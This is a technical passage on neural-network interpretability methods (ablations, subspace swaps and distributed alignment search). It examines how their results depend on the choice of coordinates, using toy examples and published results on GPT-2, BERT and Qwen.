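After the shift, zero ablation removes too much because it sets the old coordinate to −1 instead of 0. Cubing leaves 0 unchanged but moves the mean. The values 1, 1 and 4 average 2, while their cubes, 1, 1 and 64, average 22, which corresponds to 2.8 in the old coordinates. The rotation changes the results of all three ablations because it makes the first coordinate a mixture of both neurons.

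ReLU, tanh and SwiGLU layers allow only changes of coordinates that keep zero at zero, so zero ablation of their neurons gives the same result in equivalent networks. A sigmoid neuron's activation s can become 1 − s in an equivalent network, and setting it to 0 there is the same as setting it to 1 in the original. Mean ablation gives the same result in both networks. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation in their work on circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, so the arbitrary signs and scales of the model's gated units did not affect their ablations.

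An ablation can be unaffected by every permitted change of coordinates and still put the network in an unnatural state. If a neuron is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 5, a value it never takes. Resampling uses a value that does occur, but perhaps never together with the rest of the activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Swaps always stay within the region of natural activations only if every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the other, as in a box with sides parallel to the axes.

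### Removing a head and removing part of a head

Let z be an attention head's weighted average of its values, which W_O maps to the residual stream. Replacing z with Mz and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ doesn't change what the head writes. Removing the head's whole output, or replacing it with its mean or its value on another input, therefore has the same effect in every such version. The same is true of replacing the head's whole query with one from another input, because a matching change in the keys offsets any change of coordinates in the queries. Yao and colleagues point out that these query-key changes don't affect the residual stream, so they don't undermine claims about angles there.

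The effect of removing one coordinate of z, however, depends on the choice of coordinates. Let z = (2, 1) and let W_O be the identity. Setting the first coordinate to zero gives the output (0, 1). Now let M be the shear that adds the second coordinate to the first, so z becomes (3, 1) and W_O becomes W_O M⁻¹. Setting the first coordinate to zero still gives (0, 1) inside the head, but W_O M⁻¹ maps this to the output (−1, 1).

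Even for a whole head, the result of zero ablation can depend on an arbitrary choice in models with biases, such as GPT-2. Attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant vector t to all of a head's values adds W_O t to its output on every token. Subtracting W_O t from the attention block's output bias cancels this change and leaves the model's output the same. Zero ablation removes W_O t from the head's output but leaves the bias shifted, so the ablated model's output can depend on t. Mean ablation avoids the problem because the head's mean output also includes W_O t, which the bias still cancels.

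### Swapping a subspace

Let Δ be the activation on a source input minus the activation on a base input. Swapping a subspace U means splitting Δ into a part in U and a part in a complementary subspace C, then adding only the part in U to the base activation.

The result of the swap depends on C as well as U. Let U be the first axis and Δ = (1, 2). If C is the second axis, the swap adds (1, 0). If C is the line spanned by (1, 1), then Δ = (−1, 0) + (2, 2), so the swap adds (−1, 0), which is in the opposite direction.

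Researchers usually choose the orthogonal complement of U as C, which requires an inner product. The shear leaves U unchanged but turns Δ into (3, 2), so an orthogonal swap now adds (3, 0) instead of (1, 0). The shear also moves the old complement to the line through (1, 1). Using that line as C gives (3, 2) = (1, 0) + (2, 2), and the swap adds (1, 0) again. Specifying both U and C makes the swap covariant under every affine map, as it does for oblique projection.

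### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which subspaces to swap. DAS is a form of the causal abstraction test described earlier, with a rotation matrix R as the alignment map. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, so that swapping a variable's rotated coordinates gives the output that the algorithm would give. The researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, though a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number.

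In their example, a network computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates (p, q) by 20 degrees, and the output is true if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has both equal to 1. Giving the base the source's p should make the output true. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays false. Undoing the rotation, swapping p, and rotating back gives 1.88, so the output becomes true.

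DAS reached 100% swap accuracy at the first layer of a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The closest alignment that assigned whole neurons to variables reached 73%, and the best one from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. All three accuracies are for training data.

A successful alignment gives a subspace for each variable and a complement that the swap leaves unchanged. An invertible matrix maps both to the new coordinates, where the same swaps succeed equally often. The subspaces' existence and dimensions therefore don't depend on R being orthogonal, but the claim that they are perpendicular does.

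DAS can also fail when the variables' directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose the hidden layer in the example applied the shear instead, giving h = (p + q, q). Changing p now moves h along (1, 0), and changing q moves it along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation separates them exactly. A low DAS score might only mean that the variables' directions aren't perpendicular in these coordinates.

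*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes DAS as useful because it can change one variable without affecting other information. Orthogonality alone doesn't ensure this. In the sheared network, swapping the first coordinate sets p to the source's p plus the source's q minus the base's q, which is wrong whenever the source and base differ in q.

Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any invertible function in place of R, and Grant and colleagues write DAS with any invertible matrix. Searching over all invertible matrices would make the best achievable accuracy the same in all linear coordinate systems. Arbitrary nonlinear functions are too permissive, since they can fit almost any algorithm.

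An invertible change of coordinates also preserves whether one subspace lies inside another. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. They found a subspace for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% accuracy. But a second search inside that subspace found the identity of the first word with up to 98% accuracy. The network had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

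### Swaps through a dormant direction

DAS looks for directions that change the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that it can find directions the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is x. Only the third coordinate passes x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is constant on the data but changing it would change the output.

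Swapping along (1, 1, 0) from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1 changes the first two coordinates equally, even though the two hidden vectors differ along this direction because of the first coordinate. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5, the same output as swapping the third coordinate.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They used DAS to learn a direction for the order of the names, once in the neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

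| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the query weights of three attention heads that copy names. In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a component that the output weights map to zero, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. DAS found an even stronger direction after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones. The paper recommends searching in the residual stream and also checking the result by other means.

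Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that testing a direction by removing the part the output ignores would also reject good directions. In the toy network, the third axis (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and the perpendicular remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect.

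This calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than 1, although the swap formula assumes a unit vector. When the remainder is scaled to length 1, the output reaches 5. The reply's claim that scaling would make the loss even larger is wrong. But the direction (1, 1, 0) has a remainder that points the same way, so it also passes the test. The toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

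They are right that activations can vary along directions that the next weights map to zero, and that a faithful subspace needn't be perpendicular to those directions. They also note that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. Both sides reject the MLP direction as evidence that the layer represents name order, but for different reasons.

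Makelov and colleagues also give a rotation of the toy network after which (1, 1, 0) is the axis that carries the signal, while the other two are ignored and dormant. The network's function doesn't determine which description is right. They answer that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which do different jobs. So the warning depends on the boundaries between components, which a transformer's reparametrizations preserve.

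### Unnatural activations and inflated effects

Grant and colleagues found that swapping with DAS, adding mean differences and reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders all produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. They consider these changes harmless to many claims if they don't affect later layers, but not if they switch on an unused pathway. In a small ReLU circuit they built, adding a difference in class means activates a unit that is silent on every natural input, and this unit alone changes the decision.

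They reduced the problem by adding a term to the DAS objective that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a language model, a small weight on this term brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering swap accuracy. They acknowledge that closer activations can still trigger unused pathways. The term's effect also depends on the coordinates, because it uses Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

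*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for subspaces that share little information, so that their values can combine freely. In the toy network, this criterion would also rule out swapping the third coordinate alone, because the first coordinate contains the same x.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask why swapping along a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation, as in the residual-stream column above. Let w be the gradient of the output score and Δ the change the whole swap makes to the activation. For small changes, a swap along a unit vector d changes the score by (w·d)(d·Δ). Adding this up over perpendicular directions that span the space gives w·Δ, the effect of the whole swap. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole swap only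 if the others together change the score the opposite way.

A larger effect from a direction learned by DAS is not stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept, because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the push towards the desired answer grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a direction trained this way in the last hidden state moved the answer on film reviews three times as far as swapping the whole state. Across 14 models, training directions to match the effect of swapping the whole state instead brought the learned effects close to it. Inside the networks, cross-entropy DAS also had effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention.

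The amount by which a single direction's effect can exceed the whole swap's also depends on the coordinates. If w = (1, 0) and Δ = (1, 2), the whole swap has an effect of 1, and the best single direction has an effect of 1.62. Dividing the second coordinate by 4 leaves the whole swap's effect at 1 but lowers the best direction's to 1.06. The whole swap's effect is the better reference because it is the same in all coordinate systems.

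The final table assumes that later weights compensate for each change of coordinates and that the researcher uses the same inputs.

| Intervention | Changes of coordinates that preserve its effect | What it also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of a neuron | Reordering, nonzero scaling, elementwise functions that keep zero at zero | What zero means |
| Mean ablation of a neuron | Reordering, nonzero scaling, shifts | The dataset |
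| Resample ablation of a neuron | Reordering, any invertible function of each neuron | The source inputs |
| Zero ablation of a head's output | Any invertible matrix inside the head | How biases divide constants |
| Mean ablation of a head's output | Any affine map inside the head | The dataset |
| Swapping a whole layer's activation | Any invertible map | The source input |
| Swapping a subspace, orthogonal complement | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling, shifts | The inner product |
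| Swapping a subspace, stated complement | Any affine map | The choice of complement |
| Best DAS accuracy with rotations | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling, shifts | The inner product, the training objective |
| Best DAS accuracy with invertible matrices | Any affine map | The training objective |
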